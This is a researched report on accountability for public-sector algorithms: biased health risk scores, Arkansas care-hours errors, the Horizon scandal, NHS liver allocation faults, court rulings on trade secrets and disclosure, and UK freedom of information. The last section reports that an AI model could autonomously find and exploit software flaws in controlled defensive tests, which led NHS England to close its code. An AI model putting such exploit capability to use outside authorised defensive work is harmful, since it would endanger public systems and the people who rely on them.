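American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated needs, and many use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one widely used score, using data on 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at a large teaching hospital.

Although the score did not use race, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would have raised the share of black patients among those put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

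The cause was that the developers had trained the score to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had more trouble getting care. The score predicted cost accurately for both groups, so an auditor who searched the code for mistakes would have found that it worked as the developers intended.

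The researchers did not need the weights, because they had the scores, the data that went into them and the patients' later health, and they knew what the score was meant to predict. Disclosing that the score predicted cost might not have alarmed anybody, because the whole industry predicted cost and many people thought it a sensible measure. It took health records to show that the measure was unfair. The company then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, found the same problem, and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among black patients by 84 per cent.

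### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled and older people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses used their judgement to set each person's hours. The state then brought in an algorithm that used about 60 facts from a long questionnaire to place each person in a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and her assessor could tell her only that the computer had decided.

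Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer, sued the state and used the case to find out how the algorithm worked. The Verge reported in 2018 that the case had exposed two errors. The company that wrote the software had used a version that left out diabetes problems. It had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

Outcome data would have helped little, because no test establishes that someone with cerebral palsy should have 56 hours of care. People who lost hours knew that the cuts were hurting them, but they could not tell a programming mistake from a harsher policy. As in Colorado, somebody had to compare the software with the rules it was supposed to follow. The underlying method came from academics and was not especially secret, but the faults lay in the version that the public body ran, as with the Dutch probation tool OXREC.

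A state judge struck down the new method in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice of what it was introducing and a chance to comment. Citron had warned ten years earlier that automation lets agencies skip this step.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

Fujitsu ran Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock each branch should have, and made no predictions about people. When a branch had less than the total, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster responsible. More than 900 sub-postmasters faced wrongful prosecution and 13 people killed themselves, according to Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages* (2025).

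Some of the shortfalls came from bugs. In 2015, for example, a branch worker who had received one delivery of £8,000 pressed a key again when the screen did not seem to respond. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless somebody produced evidence that it had not. A sub-postmaster therefore needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of it. Seema Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more of it before her trial in October 2010. A few weeks before the trial, a Fujitsu engineer had written an internal report about a bug that caused discrepancies in branch accounts. The defence did not learn of the report, and Misra went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

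More than 500 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office together, and their expert obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. In December 2019 the High Court found that the original version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust".

Marcus Baw, a doctor and software developer, told Digital Health News that if the code had been open, somebody would have found the problem much sooner, which might have saved lives. He also pointed out that even the court could not work out what had gone wrong in every case. He is probably right that defence experts with access to the code could have explained more of the shortfalls. It is less certain that volunteers reading a huge accounting program would have found the bugs, since Heartbleed went unnoticed in public code for two years. Fujitsu's engineers had already found many of Horizon's faults. Misra mainly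 needed to see their records, so a rule that suppliers must disclose known errors would have helped her more directly than a rule about source code.

### How the NHS liver score works

In the NHS liver offering scheme, the formula was public and a patient group had described one of its faults before the scheme began.

Any system for sharing out livers needs an aim. British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the three that the NHS considered. Livers could go to the patients most likely to die soon without one (need), to those likely to live longest afterwards (utility), or to those who would gain the most extra life (benefit). NHS Blood and Transplant chose benefit. Since March 2018, its computer has calculated a Transplant Benefit Score for each suitable adult whenever a liver becomes available through the national scheme:

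score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both terms count only the next five years, so neither can be more than about 1,826 days. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the calculation uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, disease and blood results, and six about the donor. The hospital of the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Patients with certain less common conditions are on a separate list ordered by waiting time, and a random draw sends about one liver in ten to that list.

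The five-year limit works against younger patients. In an invented example, a woman of 30 would live for three years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a man of 65 would live for one year without and 15 with.

| | Woman of 30 | Man of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra years over a whole life | 35 − 3 = 32 | 15 − 1 = 14 |
| Extra years within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

She would gain more than twice as much life as he would, but her score includes only half as much benefit as his. The formula leaves out the 30 years she would live after the first five. It does include how much longer her younger body would hold out without a transplant, which lowers her score.

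In 2024, researchers modelled the score using the records of patients at Edinburgh's transplant unit and found the same pattern. The two age groups below had equally severe liver disease on the standard measures.

| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Alive without one | 861 | 263 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

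The first row hardly differs between the groups. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so the limit gives nearly everyone a figure of roughly four and a half years. The differences between patients therefore come mostly from how soon they would die without a transplant. Although the score was designed to measure benefit, it in effect measures need, and it predicts greater need in older patients.

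The developers chose five years because longer records were not readily available. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a methods paper from November 2021, explains that few patients are still waiting after two years, so statisticians had to estimate the rest of the five-year survival curve with help from other registries. The sickest patients had also tended to get livers first, so nobody saw how long they would have lived without one. The statisticians had tried to correct for this by giving some patients more weight in the calculation, but this made the margins of error much wider.

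### Who noticed the effect on younger patients

During the official consultation in 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned that the five-year limit would understate what younger people stood to gain (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues). NHS Blood and Transplant went ahead with the limit. When the scheme's developers discussed its weaknesses in a 2024 paper, they mentioned the limit but not its effect on younger patients.

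The public began to hear about it in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needed a liver. She had found out by accident that the score existed. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand, and her own liver doctors knew little about it. She then found a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team. By entering different patients' details, she could see how much age affected the score. She learned more from this query access than she had from the official documents.

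Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was wrong. Over three years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, and 285 more by other routes. These figures disprove Trivedi's claim, but they do not show that younger patients had a fair chance.

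Waiting times suggest that they did not. Before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm following longer waits* cites a BBC report that younger patients now wait 156 days longer than the over-60s.

The scheme's overall results did not show this. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after a transplant did not get worse. The longer record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that between 6 and 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10 to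 11 per cent before the scheme. A programme can save lives on average and still treat one age group badly, so somebody has to break the results down by group.

### A fault that the coefficients did not show

The score had a second fault, which affected people with liver cancer. Adding a tumour to the record of a patient without cancer, and changing nothing else, could increase the time the score predicted the patient would live without a transplant. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) drew attention to this in *The Lancet*. For most of the first three years, people with cancer rarely received a liver under the score.

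The score is a set of regression models of the readable kind that Rudin recommends, but reading them did not reveal this fault. Patients with and without cancer had separate models, built from separate groups of people. The cancer patients on record mostly had healthier livers, with a median bilirubin (a blood measure that rises as the liver fails) of 21, compared with 57 for the other patients. Each set of coefficients could look reasonable by itself. Narayanan and colleagues think the problem stayed hidden for so long because seeing it required running the same patients through both models.

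The scheme's own monitoring committee found the problem in a different way, by noticing that few cancer patients were being offered livers. In November 2019 the NHS's liver advisers set up a working group, which compared 14 simulations of how livers would have been allocated under different versions of the models. The corrected version went live in October 2022, almost three years later.

Publishing the formula would not have exposed a third fault, because the computer was not following the published policy. On 11 September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes also introduced an untested change to the liver scheme, which altered how many patients appeared on the list of named offers. Staff removed the change eight days later.

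### What NHS Blood and Transplant has done since

The 2022 update corrected the cancer fault but kept the five-year limit. In May 2023 the organisation also stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, a factor the update had included because it was statistically significant. It then reviewed the whole scheme.

Seven patient groups told the review in April 2025 that the score needed independent peer review and that the weight it gave to each factor was unclear. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also asked for quality of life to count. One patient, too ill to work by the second year of waiting, described "existing" rather than living, able to do nothing but nap on the sofa. NHS Blood and Transplant had published tables of hazard ratios, but these did not help the groups much. A statistician can see from a hazard ratio how a factor changes the risk of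 death at any moment, but a patient cannot easily work out their place in the queue from a page of them.

The draft report largely addressed the complaints. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. Its response, *NLOS*, lists recommendations for a simpler score based on need, an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, a right of appeal, and a calculator for people to work out their own priority. It also cites the report's finding that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had never happened.

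In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work would move on to implementation. One of the two people leading it is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about the cancer fault. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. The replacement has to be built and tested, and the timetable is worth watching because earlier changes stalled for five years.

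### Which access found which fault

| Fault | What exposed it | What the code or formula could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's weak sepsis warnings | One hospital's scores and patient records | That antibiotic orders raised the score |
| Racial gap in the care-management score | Scores, health records and knowledge of the target | That it predicted cost |
| Wrong home-care hours in Arkansas | The rules and software, through a lawsuit | Both mistakes |
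| False shortfalls in Horizon | The supplier's error log, through a lawsuit | Some of the bugs, to an expert with time |
| Liver score and age | The published method, then a calculator | The five-year limit |
| Liver score and cancer | Offers by patient group, and test cases | Very little at first reading |

People could use outcome data to find errors when an algorithm predicted something that could later be checked, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. They didn't need the supplier's help as long as the hospital could keep the scores and link them to its records. To find errors in entitlements like care hours, they needed the rules and the software that applied them. The same was true of the errors that Civio suspected in BOSCO, the Spanish subsidy program.

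Secrecy clearly prolonged the harm in Arkansas and at the Post Office, because the people affected had to sue to get evidence that already existed. Epic's case is less clear, because its customers had enough data to discover the weakness but not to explain it. Openness would have made the least difference to the care-management score.

The liver score is the strongest evidence against relying on publication alone. Openness did let Harrison's team build a calculator and other doctors test the score for bias. But the patient group had read the proposal correctly in 2015 and had no way to make anyone act on it. After people inside the organisation found the cancer fault, patients still waited years for the correction. A public body that publishes a formula also needs somebody whose job is to answer objections by a fixed date.

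### Faults that nobody has found

These faults are known because somebody found them and was able to say so. Nobody can count the hidden faults, so a list of scandals is poor evidence of how often closed systems go wrong. It could even make closed systems look better than open ones. Doctors published several papers on the liver score because they could rebuild it, and an equally flawed commercial score that they could not rebuild might have led to none.

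A government could get a fairer estimate by choosing tools at random, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and giving auditors full access. The Dutch audit of nine government algorithms cannot provide that estimate, because the auditors chose the algorithms partly for their risk.

Two independent audits of the same tool can also give a rough idea of what both have missed. Software engineers borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to count fish in a lake:

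estimated total faults = (found by team A × found by team B) / found by both

If one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true number is usually higher than the estimate.

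## How courts have weighed trade secrets against disclosure

The people who exposed the mistakes in Arkansas's care algorithm and in Horizon had to sue for the evidence. Software owners usually respond to such claims by saying that the software's workings are a trade secret. Judges in several countries have ruled on this argument, and their rulings differ widely, partly because some claimants wanted source code and others wanted only the reasons for an automated decision against them.

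### What a trade secret protects

Under rules that the EU adopted in 2016 and the UK kept after Brexit, information is a trade secret if it is known to few people, is worth money for that reason, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who steals the information or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not a competitor who works it out independently. The owner permanently loses protection once the information lawfully becomes public.

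Copyright continues after publication, but it protects how the code is written, not what the program does. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that copyright did not protect the functions of a program made by the software company SAS Institute, which had sued a competitor for building a program that behaved like its own. The competitor had studied the SAS program without seeing its source code.

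A supplier that published a four-item points score would therefore keep the copyright in its code, but anybody could write a new program that awarded the same points. The valuable part of a neural network is its weights, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers numbers that a computer calculated.

A company that proves something is a trade secret may still have to disclose it. The 2016 rules leave in place other laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest.

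### Whether disclosure would deter suppliers

Copying could weaken a supplier's incentive to develop a tool. Suppose a company spends £4 million developing a triage model, charges £10 per patient, and pays £2 each time to run it. It recovers its investment after 500,000 patients. If a competitor copies the weights and charges £3, the company has to match that price and needs four million patients instead.

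Trade secret law can also encourage companies to share information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth until she has seen it, and by then she has it for free. The law eases this problem by letting the seller show her the information in confidence and sue if she misuses it. The American law professor Mark Lemley has argued that companies therefore share more than they otherwise would. If he is right, a supplier with good legal protection has less reason to refuse an inspection by an NHS buyer.

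There is little evidence on whether disclosure duties drive suppliers away. The economist Ivan Png found that some American companies, mainly large or high-technology ones, spent more on research after their states strengthened trade secret law. However, those laws deal mostly with departing employees and competitors, so his result is weak evidence about disclosure to auditors or public buyers. Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde found in 2015 that most American patent applicants who could have delayed publication chose not to, but they were hoping for a patent, which would protect their inventions after publication. Anyone can download the QRISK formula, and its owner still sells a maintained version. Nobody seems to have counted the companies that withdraw from public tenders because they would have to disclose source code.

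The risk also depends on what the company has to disclose, because a competitor could sell a copy of the model's weights but could not build a product from its error rates.

### Spain's electricity discount

The most detailed judgment about the source code of a public algorithm concerns BOSCO, the software Spain uses to check who qualifies for electricity discounts. A household can qualify because its income is low, because it is officially a large family, or because its earners all live on minimum state pensions. The electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag. The company has to follow the result, and the applicant receives no reasons.

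Many eligible households went without the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that 1.1 million people received it out of a possible 5.5 million. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* gives about 1.5 million out of an estimated 4.5 million. Civio blamed the gap partly on the complicated application process, but it had also found what looked like two mistakes in the BOSCO program. BOSCO wrongly refused some widows, and it required large families to give a consent that the rules did not mention.

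In 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for BOSCO for the software's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council regarded as protected intellectual property.

Civio sued for BOSCO's code and lost twice. In December 2021 a judge accepted the intellectual property argument and added others, including public security. The National Court upheld that decision in April 2024. It relied on a government IT official's report, which warned that an attacker who had the code could find an unknown flaw, read applicants' personal data, or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The court also called BOSCO a mere tool and said judges could still check whether each decision was lawful.

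The transparency council had meanwhile changed its position. *El impacto del Caso Bosco* (Wisner Glusko, 2025) lists later decisions in which the council treated algorithms as public information, including some that calculate pensions and one that prioritises appointments for people on sick leave. When the case reached Spain's Supreme Court, the council no longer opposed Civio.

### Why the Supreme Court granted access to the code

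The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 but accepted part of the government's case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025*, 2025). Civio had argued that BOSCO was in effect a regulation, which Spanish law excludes from copyright. The judges held that BOSCO was an ordinary computer program and that the state owned the copyright.

Under Spain's transparency law, however, intellectual property does not automatically justify a refusal. The public body has to show that refusing is proportionate, given what the requester and the public would gain from access. The judges gave several reasons for thinking that this gain was large:

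- BOSCO decides whether poor households receive a social benefit, and no official takes part in the decision.
- Spanish authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and BOSCO's reasons exist only in the conditions that programmers wrote into it.
- No independent body supervised programs of this kind, so people depended on seeing the code to check them.

The judges thought the government had much less to lose. Copyright mainly exists to reward creators and let them recover their costs. The judges reasoned that this purpose matters much less when the state writes a program to carry out its own legal duties and does not sell it. They suggested that the government could limit any remaining risk of misuse by banning recipients from passing the code on, having them sign a promise to use it only for a limited purpose, or imposing a duty of confidentiality.

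They treated security similarly. They had to accept the lower courts' finding that releasing code makes any weaknesses more serious. But the government's own experts had said this was true of every program, so if it were enough to justify refusal, nobody could obtain source code under the transparency law. The code also contained no applicants' data.

Civio won access to all of the code, although its fallback request was for only the part that makes the decision. The ruling may still not lead to full publication. If the ministry imposes a duty of confidentiality, Civio will be in a similar position to an auditor, except that the government did not choose it.

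### How far the Spanish ruling reaches

Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard*, which introduces an English translation of the judgment, says the ruling requires transparency from any public algorithm that affects people's rights. Wisner Glusko reads it more narrowly, as creating no general duty to release code and leaving courts to weigh the interests in each case. She notes that another Spanish scholar, Alejandro Huergo Lora, called the ruling more noise than substance.

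The judgment gives the NHS limited help with its hardest case, which is software that belongs to a supplier. One of the court's main reasons for discounting copyright was that the state had written BOSCO itself. A company that developed a skin-cancer model to sell to hospitals has the commercial interest that the Spanish government lacked. Civio made a similar distinction in its appeal, which the Tribunal Supremo (2024) summarised when it agreed to hear the case. It argued that the intellectual property exception should protect only outside owners, not public bodies. Wisner Glusko cites two scholars who think that private development would not by itself prevent access. They may be right, because the other reasons for disclosure would still apply, but a supplier would have a stronger case for secrecy than the Spanish government had.

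The reasoning also fits BOSCO better than it would fit a neural network, whose source code would not contain the reasons the court wanted people to see. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the ruling, acknowledges in a later paper, *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública*, that the predictions of deep neural networks are hard to understand.

Access may also depend on what the software does. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which a volunteer failed to obtain the code of Debat Direct, an app for watching parliamentary debates. The app makes no decisions about people, so the strongest reasons for releasing BOSCO's code would not have applied to it.

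Civio reports that at the end of 2025, more than three months after the judgment, it was still waiting for the code and planned to enforce the ruling in 2026. It has also counted more than a thousand transparency decisions that Spanish authorities had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes Civio's next project, a €25,000 grant-funded effort to use the judgment to request other algorithms, including some in social security and public employment services, and record the arguments that agencies use to resist. Vink's account, from August 2026, mentions no findings from BOSCO's code. Civio identified the two suspected mistakes from the program's results, without access to the code.

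### Italian teachers and Austrian credit scores

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has ruled most firmly against suppliers. In 2016 the education ministry used a program to post thousands of teachers around the country. Some teachers were sent to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the jobs those teachers had wanted, and nobody could explain to them why.

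In April 2019 the Council of State ruled that the program's formula was an administrative rule in mathematical form, so people had to be able to find out who had written it, how it reached decisions, what it prioritised and which data it used. The ministry also had to explain the formula in language that showed the legal rule behind it. The teachers won because nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts.

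In a second ruling that December, the judges gave no weight to the wish for confidentiality of the companies that had built the software. They held that companies that supply tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it. This would apply to a private supplier's code as much as to the ministry's own. However, the teachers were challenging their postings, so the rulings overturned those decisions and gave the teachers a right to the program's logic, but did not order a company to hand over its code. A lower court in Rome had gone further in 2017, when it granted a teachers' union the source code of a program that the ministry used for transfers.

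The EU Court of Justice took a more cautious approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her as a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not properly explain the rating and said its method was a trade secret.

The court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. But the agency might satisfy the duty by telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, for example that she would have passed if her income had been €200 a month higher.

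An explanation of this kind reveals little of what the supplier keeps secret. It is also more reliable than many after-the-fact explanations, as long as the agency produces it by rerunning the real model with one fact changed. But she learns only about the effect of that one fact, and she still has to trust the agency to report the result honestly.

If a company believes that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The judges also ruled against an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, because it settled the outcome before anyone had looked at the case. British courts may take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

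This right applies to automated decisions, so a public body may avoid it if a member of staff makes the final decision. The right also helps only one person at a time. An applicant who learns why she failed a credit check does not learn whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men.

### Two American cases

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose method is secret, when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting, and COMPAS rated him high risk on every scale. He argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program had weighed the facts about him.

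The court rejected his argument in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the facts that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the six-year prison sentence. But it required future reports containing COMPAS scores to carry warnings for judges, including that the owner keeps the method secret, that the scores describe groups of offenders, and that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS classifies minorities.

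Loomis therefore got neither the code nor the weights. Checking the inputs is useful, as it was for the widow in the earlier example, but it could not have shown Loomis a wrong coefficient like the one in OXREC. A judge who reads the warnings learns that the score may be unreliable, but not by how much or in which direction, and so has little idea what to do. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

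Teachers in Houston did better in court a year later. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a SAS Institute program that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but neither it nor the teachers could check the calculations. Mistakes were also hard to correct because the program scored all the teachers together, so recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

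In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial. He did not order SAS to publish anything. If secret algorithms were incompatible with a fair procedure, he wrote, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The district settled that October. It agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while nobody could independently verify them, and paid $237,000 towards legal costs.

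The two cases are hard to reconcile, since prison is at least as serious as losing a job. One difference is how much each decision depended on the score. The Wisconsin judges believed the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, whereas Houston had made the scores an important part of its dismissal policy. A public body can use this distinction to keep almost any tool by describing it as only one factor among many.

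Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that American courts too often deny defendants the source code of software that helped convict them. She would rely partly on whistleblowers. An engineer who works on a program may already know about a fault that an outsider would need years of litigation to discover. American law protects employees who confidentially report a suspected breach of the law to the government, even if they reveal a trade secret in doing so. This could expose deliberate concealment, but it would do little about faults the engineers have not noticed.

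### What English courts expect of public bodies

As early as 2008, an English court ordered NICE to give the drug company Eisai a working version of a spreadsheet model. NICE had used the model to compare the costs and benefits of donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and had then restricted its use in the NHS. It had let Eisai read the spreadsheet but not run it. Eisai wanted to change the assumptions and see whether the drug still looked like poor value.

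The Court of Appeal held that a fair consultation required a working version of the model. Eisai could not comment properly on the model without testing how much the result depended on each assumption. NICE could release it to Eisai without making it public, because it already had arrangements for sharing documents in confidence with the companies it consulted. The ruling helps organisations with a right to be consulted, but it does not give a patient sent home because of a triage tool's result the right to run that tool.

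*Bridges v South Wales Police* involved a supplier that withheld data. The police had used software from the Japanese company NEC to scan the faces of passers-by in Cardiff and compare them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. An expert said he could not tell whether it was biased without details of the training data, which NEC regarded as commercially confidential.

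The Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges in August 2020. Under the Equality Act, public bodies must consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes. The judges could understand why NEC wanted to keep its data private, but held that the police still had to do everything reasonable to find out whether the software was biased. The police could not pass this duty on to a supplier. The court did not find that the software was biased or order NEC to disclose anything.

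The police could have met this duty without the training data. The South Wales and London forces commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test NEC's software, and it published the results in 2023. The laboratory ran the software on images of people whose identities were known and counted the errors. At the setting the police used, it found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups or between men and women. At lower settings, black people were more likely to be wrongly matched.

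The same duty applies to NHS bodies, which makes *Bridges* particularly useful for patients. If a hospital buys a secret skin-cancer model and is asked how well it works on dark skin, it cannot just say that the supplier won't share its data. It has to obtain convincing test results or arrange its own tests. But the duty only requires the hospital to investigate and consider the answer. It does not automatically prevent the hospital from using a tool that makes more mistakes about one group, although other parts of equality law might.

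### What the claimants received

| Case | Who owned or supplied the software | What the ruling gave |
|---|---|---|
| BOSCO, Spain | The state | Source code, possibly in confidence |
| Teachers' postings, Italy | The ministry, using outside companies | The logic, in understandable terms |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU | A credit agency | Reasons, with confidential review of disputed secrets |
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin | A private company | Warnings about the score |
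| Houston teachers, Texas | SAS Institute | A trial, which led to limits on using the scores |
| Eisai, England | NICE and its academic advisers | A working copy of the model |
| *Bridges*, England | NEC | A duty on the police to check for bias |

None of these rulings forced a private supplier to publish its model. Where a company owned the software, judges usually put the burden on the organisation using it, which had to explain the result, check for bias or risk losing the use of the tool. The supplier keeps its secret but may still lose sales, because a public body that cannot meet its duties with a product has good reason to buy another.

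### Freedom of information in the UK

Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask an NHS body about its algorithms without bringing a court case. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland has a similar law. A body that wants to withhold a supplier's information usually relies on one of these exemptions:

- The information is a trade secret, or releasing it would be likely to harm somebody's commercial interests. The body must still release it unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.
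- The supplier provided the information in confidence and could sue over its release. The Act itself contains no public interest test here, but a court would not enforce the confidence if the public interest justified disclosure, so the question comes up anyway.

A body can also refuse if disclosure would harm activities such as crime prevention or tax collection, again subject to a public interest test.

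These exemptions are similar to the Spanish ones, but they work differently in practice because British tribunals treat a release under the Act as a release to the whole world. A tribunal must choose between publishing a piece of information and withholding it, and cannot give a campaign group the code on condition that the group keeps it confidential. A tribunal can examine the disputed material in private, but its members may not have the skills to find a fault in a program.

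The Act also covers only information that the public body holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf. If a supplier runs a model on its own computers and sends the hospital only the scores, the hospital probably does not hold the weights and so cannot release them. The Act also does not require the hospital to test the model for the requester. Requests are therefore more likely to produce contracts, test reports and correspondence than code.

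Some requesters have had to challenge refusals to disclose much less information. Tom Elsbury, a tax adviser, asked HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC) whether and how it used AI when it examined companies' claims for research tax relief. HMRC first said it held relevant information but would not release it. It later refused even to confirm or deny that it held any, saying an answer could help people make false claims. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, supported HMRC.

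In August 2025 the First-tier Tribunal overruled them both and ordered HMRC to confirm or deny. It thought HMRC had not shown how an answer would help fraudsters, and that secrecy could undermine taxpayers' trust and discourage honest claims. After more than 18 months, Elsbury had won only the right to know whether the information existed. The case concerned tax collection, not a supplier's trade secrets, so it leaves open how the tribunal would treat a company's model.

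## Whether publication helps attackers and people who game the rules

Public bodies that keep an algorithm secret often say that openness would help hackers or dishonest claimants. HMRC argued that even saying whether it used AI could help people make false claims, and the Spanish government warned that BOSCO's source code would help hackers. These are separate risks. A hacker exploits a weakness in the software to get into a computer, and wants to know how the system is built and where it runs. A dishonest claimant gives the software false or convenient facts, and only needs to know the rule.

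### NHS England takes its code offline

By early 2026 AI models had become good at finding security flaws. In April the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, could find and exploit weaknesses on its own in controlled tests. Anthropic had given access to only a limited set of organisations, for defensive work. Kimmich and John (2026), who advocate open source, say in *Open by Default After AI* that NHS England began closing its code after this defensive work found flaws in the code.

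On 29 April NHS England issued guidance to staff requiring every repository (an online store for a program's code and its history of changes) to be private by default from 11 May. Teams had until 6 May to request an exemption, which the Engineering Board would grant only for an "explicit and exceptional need". Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes the reasoning that public code also reveals design decisions and configuration details that new AI models can analyse on a large scale. A spokesperson described the restriction as temporary while NHS England assessed these models.

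Saif Abed, who advises health organisations on cybersecurity, called the closures a sensible temporary step. He also expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, an earlier NHS technology body, urged people to complain to their MPs, and a petition against the closures passed 2,000 signatures within days. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) makes the main technical objection, which is that attackers can still study the running services and any copies of the code that people have already made, while independent experts lose a way to find and report faults.

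On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for government software, advised departments to keep their code open by default. Its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, accepts that source code can save an attacker some time and that AI may help them save more. But it says most of the risk comes from the weaknesses themselves and from slow repairs. Under the guidance, a team that wants to close some code should first write down who the attacker would be, what publication would add, and how this could realistically lead to harm. Any exception should be narrow and have an end date.

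An invented example shows why repair speed matters so much. Suppose attackers would take 60 days to find a flaw by probing a running service, or 30 days if they also had the code. If the NHS fixes the flaw within 20 days, publishing the code makes no difference. If it takes 90 days, the attackers get in either way, though having the code gives them an extra month of access. Secrecy keeps them out only if the repair takes between 30 and 60 days. Suppose AI then cuts the attackers' times to ten days without the code and three with it. A team that needs 20 days is too slow even if its code is private. Keeping the code private for a short time could still be useful if the NHS spent that time fixing flaws and learning to fix them faster.

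The Government Digital Service could not make NHS England follow its advice. Kimmich and John describe enforcement of its standards as inconsistent and note that NHS England has a lot of operational independence. By 17 May, counts of the closed repositories ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850. In late November, Näder reported that about a third of the repositories of four NHS-related organisations had disappeared from public view since May, including at least 152 since the start of September. He saw no sign that the temporary policy was ending.

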